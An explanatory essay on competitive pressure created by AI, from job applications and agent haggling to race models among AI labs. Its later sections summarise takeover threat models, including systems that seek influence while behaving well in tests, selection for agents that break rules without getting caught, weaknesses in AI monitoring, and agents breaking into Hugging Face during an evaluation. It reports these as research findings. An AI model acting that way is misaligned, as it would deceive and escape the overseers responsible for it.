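People compete for jobs, grades and bargains, and one person's AI can make things harder for everyone else. The economists Fred Hirsch, in the 1970s, and Robert Frank, from the 1980s on, studied competition over positional goods, such as the trading firms' speed. Hirsch compared it to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

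Suppose ten equally good applicants want the same job, and using AI makes an application twice as likely to win as one without it. If nobody uses AI, each has a 10 per cent chance. If only one applicant uses it, that person has an 18 per cent chance and the other nine drop to 9 per cent. If all ten use it, everyone is back at 10 per cent. Anyone who then gave it up alone would have a 5 per cent chance, so nobody wants to be the one who stops. If the job is worth $10,000 to each of them and the AI costs $60, giving it up saves $60 but lowers the expected value of applying by about $470. Together the ten spend $600, and each has the same chance as if nobody had used AI.

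In this invented example, AI only changes who wins. Most real uses of AI also do something else, so it matters how much of the benefit comes from beating other people.

### When anyone can write a good application

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where employers post small coding jobs and freelancers reply with a written proposal and a price. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal fitted the job. Before chatbots became common, a proposal that was one standard deviation better tailored helped a freelancer as much as cutting the price by $26, on jobs where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it took effort and freelancers who made that effort were more likely to complete the job.

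In April 2023 the website introduced a tool that writes proposals. Once such tools were widespread, employers would pay much less for a tailored proposal, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a freelancer would complete the job. Among proposals the website's own tool wrote, better-tailored ones tended to have taken less effort.

Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written proposals give employers no information. Employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19 per cent less often and the least able fifth 14 per cent more often, and average wages fell by 5 per cent. The more able freelancers usually needed higher pay to take a job, so they did badly once everyone competed mainly on price. These figures come from a model of the market before chatbots, not from observed hiring. Real employers might respond by setting a short test, for example.

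The freelancers' situation is slightly different from that of Hirsch's crowd, where people get sore feet from standing on tiptoe but keep their places. Freelancers save the time they used to spend writing, but employers can no longer tell who is good. In the simulation, freelancers as a group end up 4 per cent worse off, even counting the time saved.

A skilled freelancer can't avoid this problem by refusing to use AI, because employers can't tell writing she spent an hour on from writing a chatbot produced in seconds. Using AI doesn't help her much either, since employers no longer pay much for tailored writing. The pressure to match other people's AI use may therefore fade once everyone has done so, but she is still worse off than before.

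### When AI agents haggle

AI agents can also bargain on people's behalf. When two people haggle over a price, one person's gain is the other's loss, so a better agent for one leaves the other worse off.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models buy from and sell to one another, using real list prices for electronics, vehicles and property. The baseline was DeepSeek-R1, one of the stronger models tested, bargaining with itself. Compared with that baseline, weaker models took in 9.5 per cent less on average as sellers, and 14 per cent less in the worst case. As buyers, they paid roughly 2 per cent more. These are percentages of the price, and they can be much larger as percentages of profit. A seller whose profit is normally a fifth of the price would lose nearly half of that profit if the price fell by 9.5 per cent.

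Some agents also made mistakes that cost their side money. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, went over its budget in about 12 per cent of cases. Other agents told the seller how much they could spend and then paid more than the list price. A person with only a weak agent might therefore do better to haggle in person, or pay the list price, than to try to match a rival's AI. The experiment had no human bargainers, so we can't be sure.

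Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial in which AI agents traded people's real belongings. In December 2025, 69 employees each got $100 and told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell. Their agents then negotiated without consulting them. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead.

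For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. The average price was about $20, so a weaker agent cost its owner roughly an eighth of that on each deal. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no clear difference.

The owners hardly noticed the difference, giving the Opus deals an average of 4.05 and the Haiku deals 4.06 on a seven-point scale where 4 means fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus results and 11 preferred the Haiku results, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But nobody lost money to a stronger agent, because Anthropic carried out only the deals from one of the all-Opus runs, and people might notice a bad deal more easily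 after paying for it. Anthropic also sells Opus, so it benefits if people believe they need a stronger model.

People who can't tell that they are losing won't feel much pressure to upgrade unless somebody tells them, and companies that sell better agents have a strong incentive to do that. The upgrade might still be a poor purchase. If it gains the user about $2.50 a deal, a $20 monthly subscription pays for itself only after eight deals of this size a month. If both sides upgrade, the two effects nearly cancel out, so both pay for better agents and the price stays about the same.

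### What would people pay for everyone to quit?

People can use a product happily and still wish that nobody had it. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) tested this with more than 1,000 American college students. They first measured how much TikTok users would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. The average was $55 if everyone else carried on using TikTok, and $39 if other students on their campus were deactivating too.

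The researchers then asked the users about switching TikTok off for the whole campus, themselves included. Although the users valued TikTok at $55, they would have paid an average of $24 to have it switched off for everyone. When the researchers included students who didn't use TikTok, the average rose to $43.

These figures show why people stay on TikTok. The average user is $24 worse off than she would be on a campus without it, but if she quits alone she loses another $55, which makes her $79 worse off. Students who used a platform they wished would disappear most often gave fear of missing out as their reason.

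Even if the others were quitting, the average student still wanted $39 to quit too, which suggests that trust wouldn't be enough. This is closer to a prisoner's dilemma than to an assurance game. The reason may partly be that TikTok has plenty to watch even if nobody on campus uses it.

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, an early draft of the same research, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) asked the same questions about map apps to test whether the students simply disliked technology companies or the questions had led them to give negative answers. Students wanted to keep map apps, for themselves and for everyone else. A map is just as useful if nobody else has one, and not having one doesn't leave anybody out.

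### Is AI more like TikTok or a map?

It depends on the use, but schoolwork has some of the features of the TikTok trap. A majority of teenagers in a Pew Research Center survey used AI for schoolwork (Fortune, 2026), and a survey of American school principals found that students mainly use it for homework help and writing (Campos and Singleton, 2026). Neither finding shows whether students use AI because their classmates do.

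Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, tested this with about 2,000 parents of teenagers in the United States, Canada and Britain. Parents stated the most they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their child if 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their area used AI. The subscription normally costs $60. One parent in a hundred then received either the subscription or some money, depending on their answer, which gave parents a reason to answer honestly.

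Parents offered more when more of the other teenagers used AI. ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026), a summary from a research centre involved in the study, reports that offers rose by around $11, or more than 60 per cent, when the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20 to 80 per cent. In the invented job contest, AI is worth more to the first applicant who uses it (about $820) than to the last (about $470). The parents' offers followed the opposite pattern, which suggests they were more afraid of their child falling behind than hopeful of the child getting ahead.

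The researchers also told some of the parents about a trial in which students who had used unrestricted AI later scored nearly 20 per cent lower in maths without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about what AI does to children's abilities, but they offered about as much for the subscription as the others did. However, 57 per cent of them said they would prefer that no student could use AI, compared with 44 per cent of parents who hadn't heard about the trial.

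Bursztyn and colleagues did not find that parents thought better of AI, or were less keen on a ban, when they learned that many teenagers use it. This counts against another explanation for why parents pay more when AI is popular, which is that they take its popularity as a sign of quality. When asked why they still let their own child use AI, about 20 per cent of parents who wanted a ban mentioned the risk of falling behind, the most common kind of reason.

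This is good evidence that some parents feel they have to match. It is weaker evidence of a trap than the TikTok experiment, because parents could say they wanted a ban without giving up any money for it. They were also choosing for their children, and adults might choose differently for themselves. At work, the pressure may come from a manager rather than coworkers, as it did at the software company He et al. studied.

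The parents may find it easier to hold back than the TikTok users. In a follow-up survey of 200 parents, most said they wouldn't let their child use AI if the child's peers didn't. If they meant it, they are in an assurance game, and a school rule might be enough if they expected other families to follow it. Warnings about the risks probably wouldn't be enough, since they had almost no effect on what parents would pay.

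### The case for using it anyway

Much personal AI use, such as getting help understanding a hospital letter or practising Spanish with a chatbot, doesn't make life harder for anyone else. Even in the schoolwork experiment, parents would apparently pay about three fifths as much when 20 per cent of other teenagers used AI as when 80 per cent did. So most of the demand probably doesn't depend on how many others use it, though the experiment didn't include a scenario in which nobody else did.

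The effect on students also depends on the type of AI. Bursztyn and colleagues cite research on tutoring programs that guide a student through a problem instead of solving it. The programs helped students while they were using them and did little or no harm afterwards. A parent who buys one mainly to keep up with other families may still help the child.

Cheap access could also narrow the gaps between people. In Anthropic's market, the disadvantage of having Haiku would have disappeared if everyone had had Opus. A good programmer who writes poor English would surely welcome a tool that writes proposals, and Freelancer.com must have had many such people before chatbots. Galdin and Silbert estimate a correlation of only 0.55 between the quality of a freelancer's proposal and the freelancer's ability. But their simulation also shows that hiring can become more equal just because employers can't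 see who is better, which helps the weakest freelancers without improving anyone's programming.

### If everyone had a very powerful system

In Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, Mark Zuckerberg proposes giving everyone a superintelligence that helps them reach their own goals. He contrasts this with using superintelligence centrally to automate all valuable work, leaving people to live on handouts. Nobody has a personal superintelligence yet, so any claim about how such systems would affect competition between people is extrapolation.

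One of Zuckerberg's examples is help with being a better friend, which needn't hurt anybody. Help with negotiating a salary or winning a lawsuit puts someone else at a disadvantage. When Zhu and colleagues tested six sizes of the same model family, the larger models got better deals. If that pattern continued, someone with an ordinary assistant could do very badly against a company with a superintelligent one. This may have a limit, because a buyer can refuse any offer and go to another seller. A patient who needs a particular drug, or a tenant in a town with one big landlord, has less protection.

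Giving everyone a system might not make them equal, either. A rich person might be able to run a thousand copies on a problem for a week, while others could run theirs for only an hour. Open-weight models help spread access, but they are usually some months behind the best models, and their developers can't take them back from people who misuse them. Zuckerberg writes in his letter that Meta will have to be "careful about what we choose to open source."

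Misuse creates a more serious kind of pressure. Suppose a telephone fraud costs a criminal $5 in wages per call and brings in $3,000 from one call in a thousand, or $3 a call on average. He loses an average of $2 a call, so he has no reason to try it. If an AI can make the call for 10 cents, his average profit is $2.90 a call, and he has good reason to make millions of them. People who would have preferred a world without AI on the telephone may then need AI to screen their calls.

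In this case, an agreement among all the potential victims to hold back wouldn't help, because the criminal isn't part of it. But they don't need equally powerful AI to protect themselves. Hanging up and ringing the bank on its usual number works about as well against a very clever impostor as against a clumsy one. There may be no such simple habit for stopping attacks on computers, so most people will probably depend on defences run by their bank, phone company or email provider. Those companies would then be under pressure to keep up with the attackers, even if their customers never chose to use AI.

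## Would the pressure be stronger with superintelligence?

So far, AI has given most companies such a small advantage that their rivals can ignore it. They probably couldn't ignore a company with a superintelligent system. The argument that the pressure would grow has four steps:

1. The more capable AI becomes, the more a company gains by deploying it, and the more it loses if only its rivals do.
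2. AI that speeds up AI research can turn a small lead into a large one, so it matters more who is first.
3. As AI gets faster, human approval becomes the slowest part of any process that still requires it.
4. Companies that keep human approval lose business to those that drop it.

Gan's formula gives some idea of how much the first step matters. A racing lab would accept a month's delay only if the total benefit were at least 8.3 per cent when the prize is worth three times its business, or about 14 per cent when the prize is worth 27 times its business. But a system that valuable might also be more dangerous, so a month's delay might do more good.

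*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) illustrates the second step with a scenario in which 10,000 copies of an AI each do world-class research 100 times as fast as a person. Each copy would do 25 years of thinking in three months. Progress would be slower than this suggests, because an experiment that occupies a data centre for a week would still take a week.

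Even a much smaller speed-up would make a lead matter more. Suppose company A builds a system that makes its research ten times as fast, and company B does the same three months later. By then A has made 30 months of progress at the old pace. B now moves just as fast, so it stays three months behind, but the gap between their systems is ten times as large as it was. Whether A has won depends on what it can do with that advantage in three months.

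The last two steps concern speed. If two companies' staff take three weeks to negotiate a contract and a director takes two days to approve it, approval takes less than a tenth of the total time. If AI agents negotiate the contract in ten minutes, approval takes more than 99 per cent of the time. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) expect companies that keep strict human oversight to be at a significant disadvantage, perhaps enough to drive them out of business. Software teams already face a mild version of this problem when AI writes more code than they can read.

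### How a firm could hand over its decisions

A hypothetical wholesaler sells $100 million of building materials a year. It pays $80 million for them and has $17 million of other costs, which leaves $3 million in profit.

The wholesaler's competitors let AI do their purchasing, save $2 million each and cut their prices by 2 per cent. If the wholesaler matched the price cut without AI, its profit would fall to $1 million, so it lets AI do its purchasing too. At first, a manager approves every order. After a year without a serious mistake, the firm decides the approvals are a waste of money.

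The AI now switches suppliers several times a day, so the wholesaler's costs change by the hour, but its staff still set prices once a week. Competitors use AI to update their prices every few minutes. Builders therefore buy from the wholesaler mainly when its prices are out of date and too low, which costs it another $2 million a year. The wholesaler then gives pricing to AI as well. Nobody can check thousands of prices an hour, so managers look at the monthly profit instead.

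The wholesaler takes longer to hand over strategy. Its board meets once a month, while competitors' AI systems lease warehouses and sign long supply contracts within hours, so the best deals are gone by the time the board meets. So the directors let their AI commit $1 million without asking them, then $10 million, and eventually anything within the annual budget.

The directors can still overrule the AI, but the staff who knew the suppliers have left, and going back to manual purchasing and pricing would turn the $3 million profit into a $1 million loss. Each handover made sense given what competitors had already done. But the directors might have preferred an industry in which every board kept control of strategy, because no firm was ahead once they had all given it up.

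So far, this has mostly been good for builders, who pay less for their materials. It becomes dangerous only if the AI systems start doing things that people don't want and can't stop.

### What could go wrong after that

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, suggested one way in *What failure looks like* (2019). Machine learning is best at goals that people can measure quickly, and these differ from what people want. A police force can reduce reported crime by preventing crime or by discouraging complaints. The wholesaler's AI could raise monthly profit by finding better suppliers or by hiding faults in the materials, and the directors would see the same figure either way. Christiano expects people to fix such problems for a while by choosing better measures, until the systems are too complicated for them to understand. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

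Christiano also describes a more sudden failure. Some systems might seek influence for its own sake, and they would do well in training because being useful is a good way to gain influence. They could behave well until a war or a cyberattack gave them a chance to take control. Christiano says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. In both of his stories, he also assumes that researchers have failed to make AI that tries to do what its operators intend.

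Andrew Critch, another AI researcher, imagines many companies automating at once in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). They form a "production web" of companies that trade with one another and no longer need people. Managers lose their jobs first in one version of the story and engineers in another, but every version ends with the companies using up resources that people need to survive. Critch argues that competition can produce the same result whoever takes each step. A wholesaler that refused to automate, for example, would lose its customers to a firm that had. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant, where it can be easier to change the whole group's mind than to keep one person away.

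It isn't obvious why the story has to end badly. The automated companies have human shareholders, who would want to spend their profits on food and clean water. If each company's AI served its shareholders well, it would work hard to secure both. So the AI must stop serving its owners at some point, either because its training was flawed or because the owners keep giving up a little control to stay competitive. The wholesaler's directors gave up control in this way, but they never told their AI to ignore them.

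In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) explains how AI could drift away from what people want even if nobody intends it. Natural selection needs only three conditions: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds spread faster than others. AI systems could easily meet all three. An agent whose rule is "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it may earn more for its company, and other companies may copy it.

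Suppose one purchasing agent in a hundred is of the first kind, and that kind gains 5 per cent on the honest kind each time companies replace their agents. It would make up half of all agents after about 94 replacements. That would take nearly eight years if companies replace their agents monthly, which gives courts and regulators time to notice, but only about three months if they replace them daily.

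The dishonest agents spread only if companies profit from them on average, so large enough fines would reverse the effect. Buyers can also deliberately choose honest agents, but only if they can tell which ones are honest. Hendrycks accepts that economic and global coordination on an unprecedented scale could prevent this kind of selection.

Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned that the pressure on companies would weaken the institutions that could relieve it. Governments and companies serve people fairly well partly because they need them. About 60 per cent of American GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. If AI did most of the work, strikes would lose their force, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to voters. Those companies could also use their wealth to lobby against limits on automation.

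In the milder version of this future, people might get richer while losing influence, which would make it harder to see that anything was wrong. They might also lose the skills they would need to take back control, a danger that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* calls "enfeeblement".

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this account and a similar one, points out that both assume AI keeps progressing uninterrupted while people gradually lose power. That is a big assumption, because people losing their jobs could vote for limits on AI long before they lost the power to impose them. Very few American firms have cut jobs because of AI so far, so companies haven't gone far down the wholesaler's path. But they also haven't had AI that could run a company.

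### Is AI research already speeding up?

Developers' own figures suggest a tenfold speed-up is still some way off. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate Claude's share.

Suppose the figure means that Claude saves all the time that 26 per cent of the work used to take, while the rest takes as long as before. Research would then be about 1.35 times as fast, and a three-month lead would equal about four months of progress at the old pace. The real speed-up could be lower, since supervision takes time, or higher, if Claude also does useful work that would otherwise not get done. For the lead to equal 30 months of progress, research would have to be ten times as fast, which by the same calculation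 would require AI to save 90 per cent of the time. The current share is far below that, but it rose from almost nothing to 26 per cent in six months.

Axios reported that OpenAI announced that month that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security, in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026), reported that a person still had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. So the system speeds up research, but the need for people still limits the pace, and we can't tell from these figures how quickly that will change.

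### Would a big lead end the race?

Superintelligence would relieve the pressure if the company that had it were so far ahead that it no longer needed to keep up with rivals. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader with a large enough lead chooses full safety. A real company in that position might spend years testing its system.

This depends on the leader pulling away faster than others can copy or steal its work. No company has done this yet, and Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are still only a few months apart. The leader would also have to be careful once it had won. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the Chernobyl disaster happened at a state-run plant with no competitors.

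Even if a decisive lead did end the competition, the prospect of one would intensify the race for it, as a larger prize does in Gan's formula. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, seems to see the stakes this way. According to Axios, he said of the Chinese, "If they were to pull ahead of us on AI, then nothing else matters."

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that the winner would take everything. Even if the winner's system did exactly what it was told, catastrophic risks such as misuse would remain, and the winner would have to limit its use of the system to avoid a disaster. A country that expected to lose might also start a war to stop its rival from winning. If governments believed this, they would feel less pressure to race, but Bessent's remark suggests that at least one senior official thinks otherwise.

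### What use is a system you can't control?

A company gains nothing by deploying a system that ignores its instructions. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that racing ahead at all costs "seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in how serious the stakes are, Axios reports. On this view, the first step of the argument, that the gain from deploying AI grows with its capability, fails for superintelligence. The gain grows only while the owner stays in control, and an owner who would lose control should want to hold back regardless of what its rivals do.

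But the owner has to know that it would lose control. The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra is encouraging, but that model's faults showed up in tests, and an influence-seeking system like the one Christiano describes would behave well in tests. He also warns that companies might become so good at fixing small failures that they never have a medium-sized one that alarms them.

When several companies could deploy a superintelligent system, a mistake by any one of them is enough to release an unsafe one. If five companies each have an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that such a system is safe, the chance that at least one does so is 67 per cent. The company that deploys it will tend to be the most optimistic, and at least for a while, the others will think it has gained a huge advantage.

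A leader might also understand the danger and go ahead anyway. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* gives the example of military leaders who face a 10 per cent chance of human extinction if they automate their weapons and a 99 per cent chance of losing a war if they don't. If automating removed the risk of defeat, they would choose it as long as they considered defeat more than about a tenth as bad as extinction. If both sides reasoned this way and the dangers were independent, the chance of extinction would be 19 per cent, and neither side would have gained an advantage. A company that risks only bankruptcy by holding back has a much weaker reason to gamble like this, though the fear of shared ruin might not stop it.

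### What if safety costs little?

If a safe superintelligence were nearly as cheap and fast as an unsafe one, competition wouldn't favour the unsafe one by much, because a company could match its rivals without taking more risk. A rich company can evidently afford something like OpenAI's new monitoring, even when it adds 20 per cent to computing costs.

Safety measures such as monitoring put a company behind in a race only if they slow its research. A company whose research is 20 per cent slower than a rival's falls about five months behind in two years, which is more than the usual gap between the leading companies. If the company can keep pace by buying more computers, monitoring costs it only money.

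As AI becomes faster, waiting for human approval holds it back more, so keeping it safe without slowing it much would probably mean using AI to check AI. Christiano doubts that this would be enough. He thinks a defence works only if it understands more than the system it guards against, and that an automated defence could itself start seeking influence.

Nobody knows how to make superintelligence safe, so nobody knows how much time and money it would take. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Both statements, reported by Axios, make it hard to be confident that safety will take little time or money, though methods that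 work on today's models might also work on much stronger ones.

### Could AI help rivals trust each other?

Powerful AI might also make it easier for companies to hold back. An AI inspector could examine a rival's training records and report only whether the rival had kept its promise, without revealing trade secrets. AI negotiators could search thousands of possible agreements for one that every company preferred to racing. If this worked, companies in an assurance game could be much more confident that the others would hold back, and those in a prisoner's dilemma could agree on penalties they could enforce.

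There is a little evidence that AI systems can cooperate on behalf of rivals. The language models in Deshpande and Jacobson's simulated markets did so, at their customers' expense. Agreeing to go slowly is harder, because a company that cheated might gain a decisive lead before anyone could punish it.

The companies would also need a trustworthy inspector before they built the systems that made one necessary. The gaps that METR and Redwood found in OpenAI's monitoring suggest how hard this would be. OpenAI was monitoring its own agents on its own computers and had good reason to want the monitoring to work. An inspector would have to do the same job at a rival company that might be trying to deceive it.

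## Can rivals hold back without anyone to enforce it?

Economists disagree about whether fear of a catastrophe would make a company slow down when nobody can punish it for racing. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that a disaster that would ruin every competitor deters none of them, however bad it is. Fudenberg and Koh find that two rivals who care only about profit can slow down voluntarily if the danger is high enough. The companies understand the danger in both models, so the disagreement is mostly about what a company achieves by waiting.

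### Why a worse disaster might not deter anyone

Tan models two competitors who could each deploy artificial general intelligence. The leader, who deploys first, pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and is worth V to the leader. Otherwise it causes a disaster that costs each competitor D. The follower suffers the same disaster but gets little or nothing from the leader's success. If the follower's share of the prize is zero, the expected payoffs are

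leader: πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: −(1 − π)D.

The loss from disaster, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a company compares them. The company would rather lead than follow whenever πV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prize is $100 billion, deployment costs $10 billion, the system is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and a disaster would cost each company $1 trillion. The leader expects to lose $130 billion (80 − 200 − 10) and the follower expects to lose $200 billion, so each company tries to deploy first. If the disaster would cost each company $10 trillion instead, the expected losses rise to $1,930 billion for the leader and $2,000 billion for the follower, so leading is still better by $70 billion.

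Tan's "suicide region" is the range of prizes that would make a company deploy first even though it expects to lose by deploying. The region runs from $12.5 billion to $262.5 billion for a $1 trillion disaster, and from $12.5 billion to about $2.5 trillion for a $10 trillion disaster. So a worse disaster doesn't deter any company, and it makes more of the deployments irrational for the group.

He contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive. The follower's payoff is then about zero instead of −(1 − π)D, so that term no longer cancels. With the same numbers, a country would strike first only for a prize of more than $262.5 billion, and a more destructive war would raise that figure.

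But two AI companies could also both wait, and each would then get zero instead of losing $130 billion. Tan leaves this out because he is describing a race already under way, in which each company assumes its rival will deploy. He acknowledges that Abraham, Kavner and Moon reached a different result in 2025 by modelling the choice before the race begins. In their model, companies can both keep holding back once the loss from an AI disaster is greater than the advantage of being first.

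The cancellation also requires the danger to be exactly the same whoever deploys. Suppose the rival needs a few more months to finish its system, and safety research in those months raises the chance of a safe system from 80 to 90 per cent. The company then expects to lose $100 billion by waiting and $130 billion by leading. If a disaster would cost $1 trillion, waiting is worthwhile when it makes the rival's system at least 7 percentage points more likely to be safe than the company's own would have been. If a disaster would cost $10 trillion, 0.7 points is enough. So if waiting reduces the danger at all, the prospect of a large enough disaster will deter the company.

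A company's belief that its system is safer than its rival's can also make the race worse. If it thinks its own system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, leading is better by $170 billion, compared with $70 billion if the two were equally safe, and the gap grows with the size of the disaster. Tan calls the extra $100 billion a "saviour premium" and thinks the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all reasoned this way. The people most afraid of a catastrophe then have the strongest reason to hurry, as long as they trust themselves more than their rivals. Two rivals can easily both believe that their own system is safer, though at most one of them is right.

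Tan's race would also end if the follower got enough of the prize. In the $100 billion example, neither company would gain by deploying first if the follower received at least 44 per cent.

### When both firms would rather go slowly

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that keep earning money while they compete, and assume that slowing down reduces the danger. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total progress it has made. The safety threshold is the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, and it rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1.

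A disaster can happen only when the more capable firm is above the threshold. It could then happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard rate measures how likely this is per unit of time. Since g is less than 1, racing firms always overtake the threshold eventually. Pacing means advancing at speed g, just fast enough to stay at the threshold.

A firm's profits grow as it advances and shrink as its rival does. If A is the firm's own capability and B is its rival's, its profits are proportional to

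e^(αA − βB),

where α is larger than β. Suppose time is in years, α is 0.3, β is 0.2, g is 0.5, and the firms discount future profits at a rate r of 0.15 a year. If both firms race, each one's profits grow by 10 per cent a year (0.3 − 0.2). If both pace, they advance at half the speed and profits grow by 5 per cent a year. Suppose also that the hazard rate is the same number, λ, everywhere above the threshold. For two firms that start level on the threshold, the value of all future profits, as a multiple of this year's, is

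both pace: 1/(r − g(α − β)) = 1/(0.15 − 0.05) = 10

both race: 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) = 1/(0.05 + λ).

If λ is 0.03, roughly a 3 per cent chance of disaster each year, racing is worth 12.5 to each firm and pacing is worth 10. If λ is 0.08, racing is worth only 7.7.

Fudenberg and Koh then ask which plans form an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm could gain by changing its plan while the other keeps its own. The answer depends on two cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 0.05 and 0.15 in this example.

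- If the hazard rate is below 0.05, racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing isn't.
- If it is between 0.05 and 0.15, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above 0.15, pacing is an equilibrium and always racing isn't.

The lower cutoff is 5 percentage points a year, the extra growth that both firms get if they race instead of pacing. Pacing is worth more only if it avoids a hazard greater than that. The upper cutoff is 15 points a year, the growth that a leading firm gives up if it slows to the safe speed while its rival keeps racing. If the hazard is above that cutoff, the leader prefers to stay at the threshold until the rival catches up, even if it expects the rival to keep racing afterwards.

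Between the cutoffs, the situation is much like an assurance game, in that the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. If each plans to pace for as long as the other does and to race forever if the other speeds up, a firm that breaks away at a hazard rate of 0.08 gets 7.7 instead of 10, because its rival notices immediately and races too. Neither firm can gain a lead by breaking away, so they have no reason to do it and nobody has to enforce the restraint. But if each expects the other to race whatever happens, a firm that slows down alone loses profits while its rival keeps the danger going.

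Below the lower cutoff, the firms don't have a collective-action problem. Both would rather race, even though a hazard rate of 0.03 implies a 45 per cent chance of disaster within 20 years. Fudenberg and Koh count only the firms' lost profits, so everyone else might see this very differently. Neither firm would want an agreement, so to get them to hold back, outsiders would have to make them count more of the harm.

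Faster safety research makes restraint easier. If g is 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs fall to 0.02 and 0.06. The firms can then pace at a hazard rate of 0.03, since pacing is worth 14.3 and racing 12.5. At a rate of 0.08, always racing is no longer an equilibrium. The result is weaker if the hazard builds up gradually from zero as the firms move beyond the threshold. Racing can then remain an equilibrium even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms do.

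The firms may also be too far ahead of safety to stop. Two evenly matched firms that are already above the threshold have to pause completely until safety catches up, and a disaster could strike while they wait. With a hazard rate of 0.08, pausing is better than continuing to race only if the wait is shorter than about 2.3 years. Lifland thinks superintelligence would require many years of slowdown. If that is right, firms that far ahead of safety would probably keep racing rather than pause voluntarily.

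### What changes when firms can hide their models

A firm has more to gain by abandoning restraint if it can race in secret. Fudenberg and Koh extend the model so that a firm keeps a new system internal for a fixed time before deploying it. The system becomes visible to the rival, earns money and creates danger only once it is deployed. If the delay is L years, a firm that secretly starts racing gets ahead by (1 − g)L before its rival can react, and it keeps that lead afterwards.

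The table applies their formulas to the same two firms.

| Hazard rate | Value if both pace | Value if both race | Longest delay at which both can keep pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | None |
| 0.06 | 10 | 9.1 | 1.0 years |
| 0.08 | 10 | 7.7 | 3.1 years |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4.0 | Any |

With a hazard rate of 0.08 and a delay of four years, a firm whose rival is pacing gets 10.6 by racing in secret and 10 by pacing. Secrecy therefore turns a problem of trust into something close to a prisoner's dilemma, in which neither firm can rely on the other to pace, though both would be better off if they could.

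AI companies usually keep their models secret for months rather than years, but even that can be too long. The tolerable delay is very short when the hazard is barely high enough to make pacing worthwhile. At a hazard rate of 0.055, it is six months. Nobody knows the real hazard rate, so a company can't tell whether its rivals' secrecy is a minor nuisance or a good reason to race.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators inside each company could shorten the delay. They assume a model is harmless until the company deploys it, but that is doubtful because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. If hidden models are dangerous, racing in secret is less attractive to the company, but it exposes everyone else to a danger they can't see.

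### Nobody wants to stop first

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh study a different decision, which is when each firm stops developing for good. Both firms develop at full speed until they stop. The danger comes from advancing the technology, so it ends once both have stopped. They keep earning profits from what they have already built.

If each firm can see immediately when the other stops, the race always ends as long as the hazard eventually outgrows the profits from going further. At some point, even a firm whose rival had stopped would no longer want to continue. A firm that reaches this point knows that if it stops, its rival will immediately stop too, so both stop by then at the latest.

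The firms can still stop far too late. In one example, the hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows steadily, and a firm that is a year ahead gets 73 per cent of the market. Both firms would profit most by stopping together after about 1.0 years, when the chance that a disaster has already happened is 22 per cent. Competition can keep them going for 3.5 years, when the chance is 78 per cent. Neither will stop at 1.0 years, because the other would continue alone and take most of the market.

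Slow detection adds another problem. Fudenberg and Koh give a second example with a hazard rate of 1, so that racing leads to disaster after one year on average. If a firm needs another year on average to find out that its rival has stopped, their formulas give these values, again as multiples of current yearly profits:

- 10 if both firms stop now.
- 6.9 for a firm that races until it learns that its rival has stopped.
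- 4.7 for the rival that stopped first.
- 1.2 if both race forever.
- 0.7 for a firm that stops while its rival never does.

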